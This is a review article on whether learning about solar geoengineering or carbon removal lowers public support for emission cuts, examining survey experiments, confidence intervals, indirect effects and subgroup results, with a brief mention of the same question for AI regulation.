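# Do promised technological fixes reduce public support for precaution? The experimental evidence

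## What the worry is and how it can be tested

A person taking an online survey reads that aircraft could cool the planet by releasing fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back to space. The next question is whether she would support a tax on carbon emissions. Reading about the particles may make her less willing to pay, because there seems to be another solution. It may make her more willing, because a world that considers such a measure must be in trouble. Or it may not change her answer.

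Psychologists, economists and political scientists have run experiments on this question for more than a decade, mostly about climate change, where the precaution is cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Precaution means taking burdensome action now to prevent or limit a harm. Other forms include social distancing in an epidemic and rules on the development of artificial intelligence.

The question arises for AI because some developers expect AI systems to do much of the research that would make later, stronger systems safe and ensure they act as people intend. Hearing that promise could make people less willing to support costly rules now, make them more willing, or have no effect.

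### The technologies

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight, on the order of 1 percent of what arrives, according to Parson and Keith's review *Solar Geoengineering* (2024). The best-known version imitates volcanic eruptions, which throw sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into droplets of sulfuric acid that scatter light. Particles at about 20 kilometres stay up for more than a year and a half, while those released at ground level last a few days. The method doesn't remove carbon dioxide, so net emissions would still have to reach zero for the climate to stabilize, and the effects on particular regions would stay uncertain for decades.

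Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, by planting trees, running machines that filter the air (direct air capture) or other means. Carbon capture happens earlier, at the power plant or factory, before the gas reaches the air. Keith (2000) distinguished the two by whether the carbon dioxide has already been emitted. Capture can reduce one plant's emissions towards zero but not below it, whereas removal can counteract emissions from anywhere. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, likewise notes in its glossary that carbon capture alone takes nothing out of the atmosphere. It can remove carbon dioxide when combined with bioenergy, because the plants used as fuel took their carbon from the air as they grew.

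Experts mostly regard these technologies as additions to emission cuts. *Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an IPCC factsheet, states that removal cannot substitute for immediate and deep cuts, though every modelled scenario that limits warming to 2°C or lower by 2100 includes some of it. The worry is that other people will see the technologies as a replacement, which is easy to understand given the costs. Estimates available to Keith in 2000 suggested that cutting more than about half of emissions would cost between 100 and 500 dollars per ton of carbon, with the price rising steeply from there. Reflecting sunlight looked far cheaper, and each further bit of cooling would cost no more than the last.

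### From fire insurance to the climate

The worry is usually called "moral hazard", a term from nineteenth-century insurers, who did not fully agree on its meaning. According to Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, some meant customers who burned down their own property for the payout, while others meant customers who were merely careless. Economists later narrowed the term to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer cannot detect. For example, an owner with no intention of committing arson might decide against expensive fire protection because the building is insured.

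The phenomenon does occur in insurance, though not universally, according to evidence collected by Lin (2013) in a law review article on geoengineering. One study of compulsory car insurance found 2 percent more traffic deaths for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Workers' compensation leads to more and longer claims, but not necessarily to more injuries. Researchers attribute this to the higher premiums that employers with bad safety records pay, which give them a reason to be careful.

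Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, credit Keith with bringing the term "moral hazard" into the climate debate, although scientists had voiced the concern since the early 1980s. Keith asked whether "mere knowledge" of a cheap, low-risk geoengineering method would weaken the political will to cut emissions. He compared this to collective insurance, which can encourage behaviour that benefits individuals but harms the group. He also imagined a harder case in which countries are cutting emissions under a binding treaty, the cuts and the warming both turn out worse than expected, and the coalition behind the treaty is just strong enough to keep to its targets. Then somebody proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the damage in the worst decades. Keith argued that building it might be the right decision but would still pose a moral hazard if governments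 took it as a reason to retreat from the treaty.

The insurance analogy fits loosely, and several authors have looked for alternatives. Insurance involves two parties with different interests, but Lin pointed out that with the climate, the government that would provide the "insurance" and the public and policymakers who might reduce their efforts are largely the same people. He therefore drew on research into risk compensation, which requires no insurer. People tend to take more risks when they feel safer, as when a driver wearing a seat belt drives less carefully. Wagner and Merk call "moral hazard" a misnomer, partly because it makes any trade-off look like a moral failing, and think "crowding out" is more accurate. *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management* (McLaren, 2016) uses the term "mitigation deterrence", where "mitigation" means emission cuts, as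 it does throughout the climate literature. Jebari and colleagues like that this term covers culture and entrenched interests as well as individual choices, but they would still drop it. They argue that both it and "moral hazard" suggest a government must choose between a fix and emission cuts when it can pursue both, and that this suggestion could itself discourage emission cuts.

Parson and Keith raise two questions that renaming the worry does not answer: what baseline the lost emission cuts are measured against, and whether losing them is always bad. If solar geoengineering can partly substitute for emission cuts, a sensible plan that includes it will schedule some cuts later than a plan without it. A fall in support for cuts is harmful only if support was already too low, or if people overrate the fix. Many researchers believe that both conditions hold for the climate, but an experiment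 on attitudes does not establish either.

It is safer to name the measured effects separately from any judgment about them. "Crowding out" is a measured fall in support for precaution after people learn of a technological fix, and "crowding in" is a measured rise. "Moral hazard" refers to the worry that promised fixes reduce this support.

### Whose behaviour would change

In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, an early British experiment on how people judge that argument, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) distinguished three levels at which the effect could work. At the individual level, someone who had meant to drive less no longer tries. At the social level, she keeps to her plan but expects her neighbours to make less effort, and the shared sense of urgency may fade. At the political level, ministers move money and attention away from emission cuts.

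Each of these can happen without the others. A government might weaken its climate plan without any change in public opinion, if fossil fuel companies persuade it that a fix has made the plan unnecessary. Parson and Keith regard something close to this as the real concern. They worry about political decisions made under pressure from organised interests, which studies of individual decisions do not test. The carbon tax question in the survey falls between levels, since it records a private opinion about a public decision. Politicians do respond to such opinions, so they are worth measuring, but a respondent's answer is weak evidence of how a parliament would vote.

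Lin explains that watching real politics is not a workable alternative because nobody can observe the climate policy that a country would have adopted if it had never heard of geoengineering. A finding that arrived after governments had deployed the technology would also come too late to be of much use.

### What a survey experiment can show

The simplest method is to ask people whether news of a fix would weaken their support for precaution, but their answers deserve little trust. People are poor at predicting what would change their views, and many tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents (acquiescence bias). Wagner and Merk cite research suggesting that this bias may account for much of the mild agreement with the moral hazard argument in earlier surveys.

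Comparing people who already know about solar geoengineering with people who do not is also of limited help. The first group probably reads more science news and may differ in politics and education. Any of these differences could explain a gap in support for a carbon tax.

A survey experiment avoids both difficulties by randomly assigning what respondents read. Some read a text about the fix, while a control group reads either nothing or a text that doesn't mention it. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference, even if respondents don't realize it affected them.

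What an experiment measures depends on what the control group reads. If the control group reads nothing, a text on solar geoengineering both introduces a fix and reminds the treatment group of climate change. Some studies could instead give the control group a text on climate change that leaves out the fix, so that the two texts differ mainly in whether they mention it. Two studies with the same treatment text can therefore measure different effects.

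Studies also use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary between people. If support for a carbon tax is measured from 1 to 5 and has an SD of one point, an effect of 0.1 SD is a tenth of a point. That is equivalent to one respondent in ten moving up a point and the other nine not changing. If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the text would be at about the 54th percentile of the control group. This shift is small, but it results from a few minutes' reading and might matter in a close referendum.

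Small effects are hard to detect. With *n* people in each of two groups, chance typically shifts the difference between them by about √(2/*n*) SD, which is called the standard error. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. With 200 people per group, the standard error is 0.1 SD. If the text really does shift support by 0.1 SD, only about one study of this size in six will find a significant effect, and the other five will report "no significant effect" even though there is one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, a researcher needs nearly 1,600 people in each group.

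A study can find no significant effect even when a real effect exists. The confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, shows how large that effect could be. If a study with 200 people per group estimates the effect at exactly zero, the interval runs from about −0.20 to +0.20 SD, which is wide enough to include crowding out or crowding in large enough to matter. With 2,000 per group, it runs from about −0.06 to +0.06 SD, and a reader can fairly conclude that this text had very little effect on average in this population.

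### Reassurance and alarm

"On average" hides a good deal, because there are reasons to expect news of a fix to push people in both directions.

One way a promised fix could reduce support for precaution is by reassuring people. If the danger looks smaller, they do less to prevent it. Lin saw signs of this in a British public dialogue on geoengineering. Participants considered stratospheric particles effective despite having heard about the difficulties, and described the method as "easy to switch off", although a sudden stop could make temperatures rebound rapidly.

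A proposed fix may instead alarm people. Somebody who learns that scientists are considering a remedy as drastic as putting acid droplets in the stratosphere may conclude that climate change is worse than she thought. Corner and Pidgeon recall focus groups held for a 2009 report by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, in which several participants said they would do more to save energy if they saw government and industry investing in geoengineering. Lin doubts that this effect is large. He argues that the prospect of adapting to flooded coastlines has not prompted a rush to cut emissions, so it would be odd if a seemingly cheap technical remedy did. But his comparison lacks a control group too. Emission cuts might have gone even more slowly without any talk of adaptation, and Lin grants that there is little data on this.

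Wagner and Merk illustrate both paths with the example of two patients who are prescribed statins. One, who exercises sensibly, then exercises a little less, and the other, who never exercised, takes the prescription as a warning and starts.

An invented example shows what the two paths can do to a result. Suppose a text about solar geoengineering lowers perceived threat by 0.10 SD, and each SD of perceived threat carries 0.5 SD of support for a carbon tax. Reassurance then changes support by

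−0.10 × 0.5 = −0.05 SD.

Suppose the same text also leaves people feeling that the situation must be desperate if scientists are considering this, and that the feeling, which a separate question picks up, adds 0.06 SD of support. The sum is

−0.05 + 0.06 = +0.01 SD.

The −0.05 and the +0.06 are indirect effects, which run through an intermediate factor, here a perception or a feeling. The +0.01 is the total effect, which a plain comparison with the control group estimates. The direct effect is the part of the total that does not run through any intermediate factor the researcher measured. It is zero in this example only because the imaginary researcher asked about both perceived threat and alarm. If she had asked only about perceived threat, the effect of alarm would have appeared as an unexplained direct effect of +0.06.

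An ordinary survey could not distinguish a total effect of +0.01 SD from zero, because that would take more than 150,000 people per group. The study would report no significant effect, which would be correct for the average but would hide two real effects that nearly cancel out. Both effects might occur in the same readers, or each might occur in different readers.

Indirect effects are also weaker evidence than total effects. Participants were randomly assigned to read the text, so the drop in perceived threat can safely be attributed to it, but their level of perceived threat was not randomly assigned. People who see climate change as a grave danger may favour a carbon tax for other reasons, such as their politics, and the figure of 0.5 would then overstate how much a change in perceived threat affects support. A study can report a "significant indirect effect" without detecting any change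 in support, and such a result gives reason to suspect crowding out but does not measure it.

Still, the paths matter for prediction because the balance between them may differ from one text to the next. If we removed the acid and the desperation from the invented text but left in the promise of a cooler planet, the alarm might disappear while the reassurance remained. The total effect would then fall from +0.01 to −0.05.

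## Survey experiments on solar geoengineering

Few people know what solar geoengineering is, so a short text in a survey can be the first they hear of it. *The public remain uninformed*, a study of opinion in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, found that people in all four countries knew little about climate engineering. Respondents viewed all six techniques in the study unfavourably, and liked those that reflect sunlight less than those that remove carbon.

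Researchers in Britain and the United States have tested whether telling people about solar geoengineering lowers their support for emission cuts. The teams discussed here used short, mostly neutral texts, and none found a fall in average support. One team reported a rise, but that result depends on a questionable choice in the analysis.

### Average support

In an experiment published in 2016, some members of a nationally representative British sample read a brief introduction to solar geoengineering, and everyone answered questions about paying taxes on polluting energy and about trust in climate science. For most people, the introduction made no difference to either answer. The author concluded that hearing about the technology was unlikely to erode support for emission cuts.

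*In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) reports eight American experiments, with 2,514 participants in total, that tested whether material about solar geoengineering and carbon removal, of the kind people might see in the news, reduced commitment to emission cuts. It found no compelling evidence of a strong or reliable effect. *Geoengineering and Licensing* (Austin, 2020), a master's thesis that Converse supervised, had already reported much the same from seven experiments with 1,985 participants. It measured how urgent emission cuts felt to participants and how motivated they were to behave in environmentally friendly ways. The thesis and the article probably share most of their data, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

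Each of the eight null results is weak evidence on its own, because the experiments averaged only 314 participants. If each had two equal groups, the standard error was about 0.11 SD, and a single experiment would have missed even an effect of 0.2 SD more than half the time. If all eight measured the same thing, pooling them would reduce the standard error to about 0.04 SD, which would probably be enough to detect a consistent fall of 0.1 SD. But Austin deliberately varied the circumstances between experiments to look for those in which a fall might occur, and a fall confined to one of them could have been missed.

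Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, asked Americans how they would vote in a national referendum on a carbon tax. They chose this more concrete outcome because people tend to support climate policy in general more than they support any particular measure. They based the proposal on one that Washington state put to its voters in 2018. The tax would start at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and cost the average person about $10 a month, and the revenue would pay for clean energy, clean air and water, and local development.

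Cherry and colleagues ran their survey on June 4, 2020. They dropped 168 people who failed to add 3 and 2 correctly, which left 1,571 respondents, with women and graduates overrepresented. Everyone first answered three questions about whether climate change is happening, what causes it and how serious it is. A randomly chosen half then read an illustrated summary of solar geoengineering, adapted from earlier opinion research, while the other half went straight to the referendum.

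The tax was supported by 65.5 percent of those who had read nothing about geoengineering and 68.7 percent of those who had read the summary. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p below 0.05). Its p-value is 0.172, which means that if the summary had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 17 times in 100.

The vote result makes a large fall in support unlikely. A p-value of 0.172 corresponds to a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −1.4 to +7.8 points. The vote is therefore better evidence against substantial crowding out than for crowding in.

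### Controlling for answers given after the text

Cherry and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the text significantly increased support, based on a second analysis that put the effect at 3.5 points (p = 0.040). That analysis adjusted for respondents' age, gender, education, concern about climate change and cultural worldview, and for whether they thought the tax would reduce emissions or hurt the local economy.

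This kind of adjustment is normal and often useful. Votes on a carbon tax vary for many reasons unrelated to the text. If older people tend to oppose the tax, adjusting for age removes some of that variation and makes the effect of the text easier to see. Here the estimate hardly changed, but the standard error fell from about 2.3 to 1.7 points. Most of the change in the p-value comes from that smaller error. If the estimate had stayed at 3.2 points, the p-value would have been about 0.06.

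The researchers asked some of the questions too late. Respondents gave their two opinions about the tax after reading the text and voting, and answered the worldview questions even later. A research team that ran a larger American experiment in April 2024 criticised this choice, and made the same complaint about a German study of carbon offsets. Random assignment does not balance answers that the text may have influenced, and adjusting for those answers can bring back the differences between groups that randomization removed.

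A hypothetical example shows how an effect can appear where none exists. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and the text makes ten supporters of the tax doubt that it will work. All ten still vote for it, perhaps on principle, so the text has changed no votes.

| Number voting yes | Did not read the text | Read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the tax would work | 54 of 60 (90%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
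| Doubt that it would work | 8 of 40 (20%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 | 62 of 100 |

The bottom row correctly shows no effect. A researcher who adjusts for belief that the tax would work compares readers with non-readers separately among believers and doubters. She finds that support is 2 points lower among believers who read the text and 16 points higher among doubters who did. A standard regression averages these into a rise of about 6 points. Support is higher among the doubters in the right-hand column only because ten supporters have joined them. If the text had instead persuaded ten opponents that the tax would work, but they had remained opposed, the same method would have produced a fall of 6 points.

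Asking people after the vote how effective the tax is also creates a problem, because those who have just voted for it may call it effective to justify their choice. If they do, adjusting for their answers partly controls for the vote itself.

Nobody can tell from the published figures how much this bias affects the carbon tax result. The adjusted and unadjusted estimates are close, so there is little sign that the adjustment created the rise. But randomization protects only the unadjusted comparison, which is not statistically significant. Cherry and colleagues also asked how high a priority the United States should give to cutting emissions, and left the two opinions about the tax out of that analysis. The text raised the priority people gave to cuts (p = 0.060). The researchers called this significant too, though it misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

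Some later accounts of the literature make the evidence for a rise look broader than it is. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) says in its introduction that earlier research largely found that information about solar geoengineering increases efforts to cut emissions. The works it cites include the British experiment and Austin and Converse, neither of which found such an increase. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) calls the earlier results mixed, which is fairer, although a good share of those studies found no effect in either direction.

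### How large a fall could remain hidden

The 2024 experiment, published in 2025, gives the most precise estimate among these surveys. The researchers recruited 2,509 US residents through an online panel, with quotas for gender and party. They preregistered their analysis plan, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. They departed from the plan only by keeping 171 people they had intended to exclude for answering too fast or too slowly or for failing an attention check. Excluding these people did not substantively change the results.

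Everyone began with an explanation of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, like a blanket, and how past emissions will go on doing so for hundreds or even thousands of years. The control group was therefore thinking about climate change as well. Chance then assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The control group read nothing more.
- The emission cuts group read that reducing emissions is essential, with a list of key steps and a picture of solar panels and wind turbines.
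- The geoengineering group read that emission cuts will not immediately repair the atmosphere and that scientists are studying other ways to cool the planet. A description of stratospheric particles followed, with benefits, risks and a diagram.
- The fourth group read both messages, the one on emission cuts first.

The fourth group matters because a person who hears about geoengineering in the news may well hear about wind turbines in the same report.

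Most people who read the geoengineering message took it in. The researchers listed four technologies, two of them made up, and asked which ones some experts consider promising. About 70 percent of those who had read the message chose releasing sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, compared with about 20 percent of those who had not. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain a null result on policy.

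At the end of the survey, respondents rated eight policies on a scale from 1 to 5. The policies, taken from an earlier experiment by Raimi and colleagues, were an international treaty on emissions, stricter fuel efficiency standards, subsidies for renewable energy, a carbon tax, more nuclear power, rules on energy conservation, cuts in industrial emissions, and subsidies for clean energy research. The researchers averaged the eight ratings into an index of support for emission cuts.

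None of the messages changed the index significantly, though all the estimates were slightly positive. The combined message raised support by 0.053 SD compared with the control group (p = 0.099). Weighting the sample to resemble the US population, which is older and has fewer graduates, did not produce a significant effect either.

These two numbers are enough to work out the confidence interval. In a bell curve, a two-sided p-value of 0.099 belongs to an estimate about 1.65 standard errors away from zero. The standard error is therefore

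0.053 / 1.65 ≈ 0.032 SD,

and the 95 percent interval is

0.053 ± 1.96 × 0.032, or about −0.01 to +0.12 SD.

The data are consistent with no effect or with a rise in support of a tenth of a standard deviation, but not very consistent with a fall of more than about a hundredth. The combined message therefore seems to have caused little or no crowding out.

The interval is narrow for groups of this size. With about 627 people in each, a plain comparison would have a standard error of about 0.056 SD. The researchers reduced it by adjusting for political ideology, concern about global warming, belief that humans cause it, and belief that one can do something about it. They had measured all four before anybody read a message, unlike the opinions about the carbon tax in the referendum experiment, so the messages could not have affected these answers. The adjustment improved precision about as much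 as tripling the sample would have. This suggests that the four answers account for about two thirds of the variation in support for the policies, which may be one reason a few paragraphs had so little effect.

The evidence against crowding out is almost as strong for the geoengineering message on its own. The group that received it was about as large, so the standard error should be similar, and the estimate was also above zero. Falls of more than about 0.06 SD are therefore hard to reconcile with the data. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the different effects that a more enthusiastic text or years of news coverage might have. The researchers also caution that an actual programme to cool the planet could affect opinion quite differently.

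They also looked at the eight policies separately. Support for nuclear power was somewhat higher among people who had read about geoengineering, and support for encouraging people to use less energy was slightly higher after any of the three messages. Neither effect of the geoengineering message was significant at the usual level. With 24 comparisons (three messages and eight policies), about one would be significant by chance alone, so these results are at best ideas for a later study.

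### Beliefs that did change

Before rating the policies, respondents answered several questions about global warming and technology. The geoengineering message, with or without the message on emission cuts, clearly affected these answers.

Reading about a risky plan to spray particles into the stratosphere increased agreement that, without emission cuts now, responding to global warming will probably require unproven technologies with harmful consequences. The increase was 0.195 SD (p < 0.001), much larger than any of the policy results. Some of it may simply reflect comprehension. People who have just read about such a plan have good reason to agree that such plans exist, so their agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they have become afraid.

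News of geoengineering reduced respondents' agreement that technology has a good chance of completely solving global warming within 50 years without significant emission cuts, by 0.144 SD, again with a p-value below 0.001. This result is harder to reconcile with the moral hazard argument, which predicts that such news would reassure people and so raise agreement. Both results remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several beliefs at once.

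This may be because many people start out vaguely confident that somebody will invent a fix. A concrete proposal that involves sulfuric acid and comes with a list of risks may seem worse than whatever they had imagined. The message on emission cuts also reduced belief in a fix, but by less (p = 0.036 for the difference).

The evidence on worry is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The researchers write there that balanced information about geoengineering increases average concern about global warming, but not when combined with the message on emission cuts. Among all participants who read about geoengineering, worry rose by only 0.036 SD (p = 0.066), with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.07. The geoengineering message alone raised worry significantly compared with the control group. But the difference between reading it alone and reading it with the emission-cuts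 message was not significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that adding the emission-cuts message reduces worry.

The order of the messages, and whether they appeared together, mattered more clearly for another belief, that humanity can limit warming by cutting emissions now. People who read both messages believed this more than the control group did, by 0.079 SD. The estimated effect of the geoengineering message alone was negative, and the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). This is the closest the experiment came to a worrying result, because readers who learn only that emission cuts won't cool the planet soon, and that scientists are looking elsewhere, may become slightly less convinced that cuts work.

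None of this had a detectable effect on policy support in the survey. Fear of unproven technology may have little to do with whether people want stricter fuel standards, or opposite effects through different beliefs may have roughly cancelled out. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

They attribute the lack of crowding out partly to their balanced text, and recommend that communicators present geoengineering as a risky addition to emission cuts. That may be good advice, but everyone in the geoengineering groups read the same balanced description. Testing whether the balance mattered would require comparing that description with a less balanced one.

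### Which readers respond

Two of these teams also checked whether the effect on support for emission cuts differed between groups of readers, and they got opposite results.

Cherry and colleagues measured cultural worldviews with a questionnaire that Kahan and colleagues had developed. Four statements concern hierarchy and equality, and four concern individual self-sufficiency and collective responsibility. People who score above average on the first four count as hierarchical, and those who score below average count as egalitarian. Scores on the other four statements divide the same people into individualists and communitarians.

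The text had an apparent effect only on the egalitarian and communitarian side:

| Worldview | Support without the text | Support with the text | Adjusted effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 79.8% | 86.1% | +6.9 (p = 0.001) |
| Hierarchical | 45.6% | 45.7% | −1.4 (p = 0.622) |
| Communitarian | 79.4% | 85.6% | +6.1 (p = 0.006) |
| Individualist | 47.0% | 46.7% | +0.4 (p = 0.892) |

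The egalitarian and communitarian rows are not independent findings, because many people belong to both groups. Asking worldview questions after the text also raises the problem from the invented example, that the text may affect the answers, though a person's views on equality are less likely to shift in five minutes than her opinion of a tax she has just voted on.

The difference between the groups matters more. An effect can be significant among egalitarians and not among hierarchical people even if its true size is the same in both, because chance can raise one estimate and lower the other. In the unadjusted percentages, support rose about 6 points more among egalitarians than among hierarchical people, assuming that half of each group read the text. The standard error is between 4 and 5 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The adjusted figures seem to give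 stronger evidence of a difference, but they depend on the questionable controls.

In the 2024 experiment, the subgroup results point weakly in the opposite direction. Among people who said beforehand that they were slightly or not at all concerned about global warming, the geoengineering message raised support for emission cuts by about 0.12 SD. The estimate was slightly negative among liberals and slightly positive among everyone else. A similar pattern appeared for people who doubted that humans cause most of the warming, though the effect in that group was not significant. In each case the difference between the subgroup and the remaining respondents just missed significance, with p-values of 0.051, 0.059 and 0.055. The unconcerned, the non-liberal and the doubtful are largely the same people, so these three results are not separate pieces of evidence.

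The researchers suggest a ceiling effect. Liberals who are already worried about the climate support most of the eight policies, so only the less concerned have much room to increase their support. This makes sense for their own data, but it doesn't explain the carbon tax vote, where support changed in the group already at 80 percent but not in the group at 46 percent, which had more room to rise.

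In the British experiment, hearing about solar geoengineering increased trust in climate science among political conservatives, but only when they had first answered the question about taxes. The author took this as partial support for the theory that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike the government regulation it seems to call for. On that theory, the question reminds conservatives of taxes, and learning about a remedy that isn't a tax then makes the science easier for them to accept. Greater trust did not lead to a general willingness to pay.

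Something similar might reconcile the two American results. The referendum offered only a carbon tax, which people who value self-sufficiency are especially likely to reject. The eight-policy index includes nuclear power and research subsidies, which a person can support without wanting a new tax. News of geoengineering might then make unconcerned conservatives somewhat more open to climate policy in general without changing their opposition to a carbon tax. Nobody has tested this. To do so, researchers would need to ask participants about their worldview and concern before they read the text, then ask the same participants about both the referendum and the wider list of policies.

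## Survey experiments on carbon removal and carbon capture

Carbon removal seems more likely than solar geoengineering to reduce support for emission cuts. Planting trees or filtering the air is less alarming than spraying acid droplets into the stratosphere. Removal also addresses the cause of warming, since a ton of carbon dioxide taken out of the air seems to cancel a ton put in. If alarm keeps news of solar geoengineering from lowering support for emission cuts, news of carbon removal should lower that support more readily.

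An American experiment from 2017 is often cited as evidence that learning about carbon removal reduces support for climate policy. Reading about some removal methods made climate change seem less threatening, and people who saw less of a threat supported climate policy less. But this is an indirect effect, not an overall fall in support. The same four researchers found little or no effect when they tested this again five years later.

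### Perceived threat in the 2017 experiment

The researchers surveyed 984 US adults online. Some participants read about carbon removal in general, while others read about reforestation, direct air capture, or bioenergy combined with carbon capture. The researchers compared each group with a control group on how threatening participants found climate change and how strongly they supported policies to cut emissions.

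The texts on carbon removal in general, direct air capture, and bioenergy with carbon capture lowered support indirectly, by making climate change seem less of a threat. The fourth text, on reforestation, had no such indirect effect and directly raised support among conservatives. The paper's abstract doesn't report an overall fall in support after any of the texts, and the simple comparison between groups is in the supplementary material.

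The indirect effect was stronger among conservatives than among liberals because conservatives' support for policy was more closely tied to how much threat they perceived. In the main statistical model, the strength of this tie could vary with political ideology, but the fall in perceived threat was held the same across the political spectrum, so the result doesn't mean that the texts reassured conservatives more. Conservatives may want to be convinced of the danger before they support a treaty on emissions, which liberals may favour however serious they think the danger is.

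EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, presented the result more boldly. In its summary, EPIC said that knowing about removal could put wider climate efforts at risk, and quoted Kim Wolske, one of the researchers, as saying that talk of removal "undermines" support for climate policies even among moderates and liberals. Most readers would take this to mean that people who read about removal ended up less supportive than people who didn't, but an indirect effect can't establish that.

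The same summary offers two explanations for the reforestation result. One is that new forests would remove relatively little carbon, so people may not have expected them to reduce the threat much. The other is that trees seem more natural than machines. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the reforestation text differed from the others in both respects. A researcher could test the first by describing the same method to everyone and varying only how much carbon it is said to remove.

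### Why an indirect effect can be significant without a fall in support

As usual with indirect effects, the correlation between threat and support may partly reflect other differences between people. Another difficulty is that a test for an indirect effect can be much more sensitive than a test for a total effect of the same size.

If the 984 participants were split evenly, each of the five groups had about 197 people, and a comparison between one text and the control group had a standard error of about 0.10 SD. Suppose that a text lowers perceived threat by 0.25 SD, and that each SD of perceived threat goes with 0.5 SD of policy support. The indirect effect is

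−0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125 SD.

The −0.25 has a standard error of 0.10, or 0.05 after multiplying by 0.5. The uncertainty in the 0.5 adds very little, because nearly 400 people contribute to that estimate. The indirect effect of −0.125 SD is therefore significant, at about 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the text affects support in no other way, the total effect is also −0.125 SD. But its standard error is still 0.10, because support varies for many reasons besides perceived threat, so the total effect is only 1.25 standard errors from zero and not significant.

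The indirect effect could therefore be real even though the experiment found no total effect. But the extra sensitivity depends on the association between threat and support being entirely causal, which the experiment didn't test.

Suppose instead that lowering perceived threat by one SD reduces support by only 0.2 SD, and that the rest of the tie comes from politics and other differences between people. The text then really changes support by −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05 SD. An analysis that uses the observed figure of 0.5 still reports an indirect effect of −0.125 SD. Since the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total, it also reports a direct effect of +0.075 SD:

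−0.125 + 0.075 = −0.05 SD.

The positive direct effect here is an artefact, because it only corrects for an indirect effect that was too large. It does not show that anything in the text encouraged people to support emission cuts.

This matters for the 2017 results because positive direct effects partly offset some of the indirect ones. Those direct effects may have arisen because readers took the need for removal as a sign that climate change is serious. They may also have arisen because the link between threat and support was overestimated, in which case the true fall in support was smaller than the indirect effect suggests. Adjusting for political ideology only partly solves the second problem, because people with the same ideology still differ in many ways that affect their answers about both threat and support.

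### With the danger already in mind

By 2022, experiments on carbon removal and solar geoengineering had variously reported that support fell, rose or stayed the same. Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, who ran the 2017 experiment, suspected that the results differed partly because participants had read different texts. One text might describe a removal method and say little about climate change, while another might first remind readers of floods and heat waves. Their 2022 paper, *Moral hazard or not?*, reports two experiments on this.

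Their first experiment was part of the National Surveys on Energy and Environment, a series of American opinion surveys. It tested a message about removal alone and whether responses varied with political ideology. The second had four conditions, according to the University of Michigan press release *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (Ford School, 2022). It tested information on removal and information on the effects of climate change, separately and together.

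With these four groups, the researchers could estimate the effect of mentioning carbon removal both on people who had just read about the dangers of climate change and on people who had not. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo consider it essential to separate the effect of a technological fix from the effect of being reminded of climate change.

The results were mostly null. Information about removal had minimal effects on support for emission cuts or on perceived threat, even when readers had learned about the risks of climate change. The finding on perceived threat matters more for the 2017 study, which argues that support falls because perceived threat falls first. If perceived threat barely falls, the indirect effect on support must be tiny too, however closely the two are linked.

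Information about the effects of climate change raised perceived threat, which in turn raised policy support. That increase is also indirect and has the same weakness as the earlier decrease. Hart and colleagues found no evidence that information about carbon removal itself raised support.

The first experiment showed signs of a very small fall in support, but they depended on whether the analysis controlled for political ideology, which suggests that any effect was barely large enough for the experiment to detect. Even randomly assigned groups differ a little by chance. If the people who read about removal happened to be 0.1 SD more conservative than the control group, and each SD of conservatism went with 0.6 SD less support for emission cuts, the readers would be 0.06 SD less supportive even if the text had no effect. Controlling for ideology removes this difference. It can also reveal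 a real effect that a chance difference has hidden, so the adjusted estimate is usually better, provided that researchers chose the adjustment in advance.

Hart was much less concerned about moral hazard than his team had been in its earlier conclusion. He said in the press release that its effects are likely to be very small even when they occur, and that communicators "shouldn't be overly concerned" about discussing technologies such as carbon capture. The experiments support this for short descriptions of carbon removal, but they did not test carbon capture at power plants, even though he used carbon capture as his example.

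The eight small experiments by Austin and Converse, which included material on removal, also found no reliable fall in commitment to emission cuts. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people, found little sign of crowding out or crowding in from most of its messages. The evidence for crowding out by carbon removal therefore comes largely from indirect effects in one experiment, and the same team's later work did not clearly reproduce them.

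### Support for the fix and support for emission cuts

Many experiments on carbon removal measure support for the technology rather than its effect on support for other climate policies. A person can support both direct air capture and a carbon tax, or oppose both, so her opinion of direct air capture is little evidence of whether it has reduced her support for the tax.

*The role of framing in public support for direct air capture* (Sloot and Bostrom, 2024) is described in its subtitle as a moral hazard experiment, but it concerns a further consequence of the moral hazard worry. People who fear that carbon removal will weaken emission cuts may reject removal, even though current climate targets probably require it. Sloot and Bostrom wanted to know which descriptions of removal would avoid this reaction.

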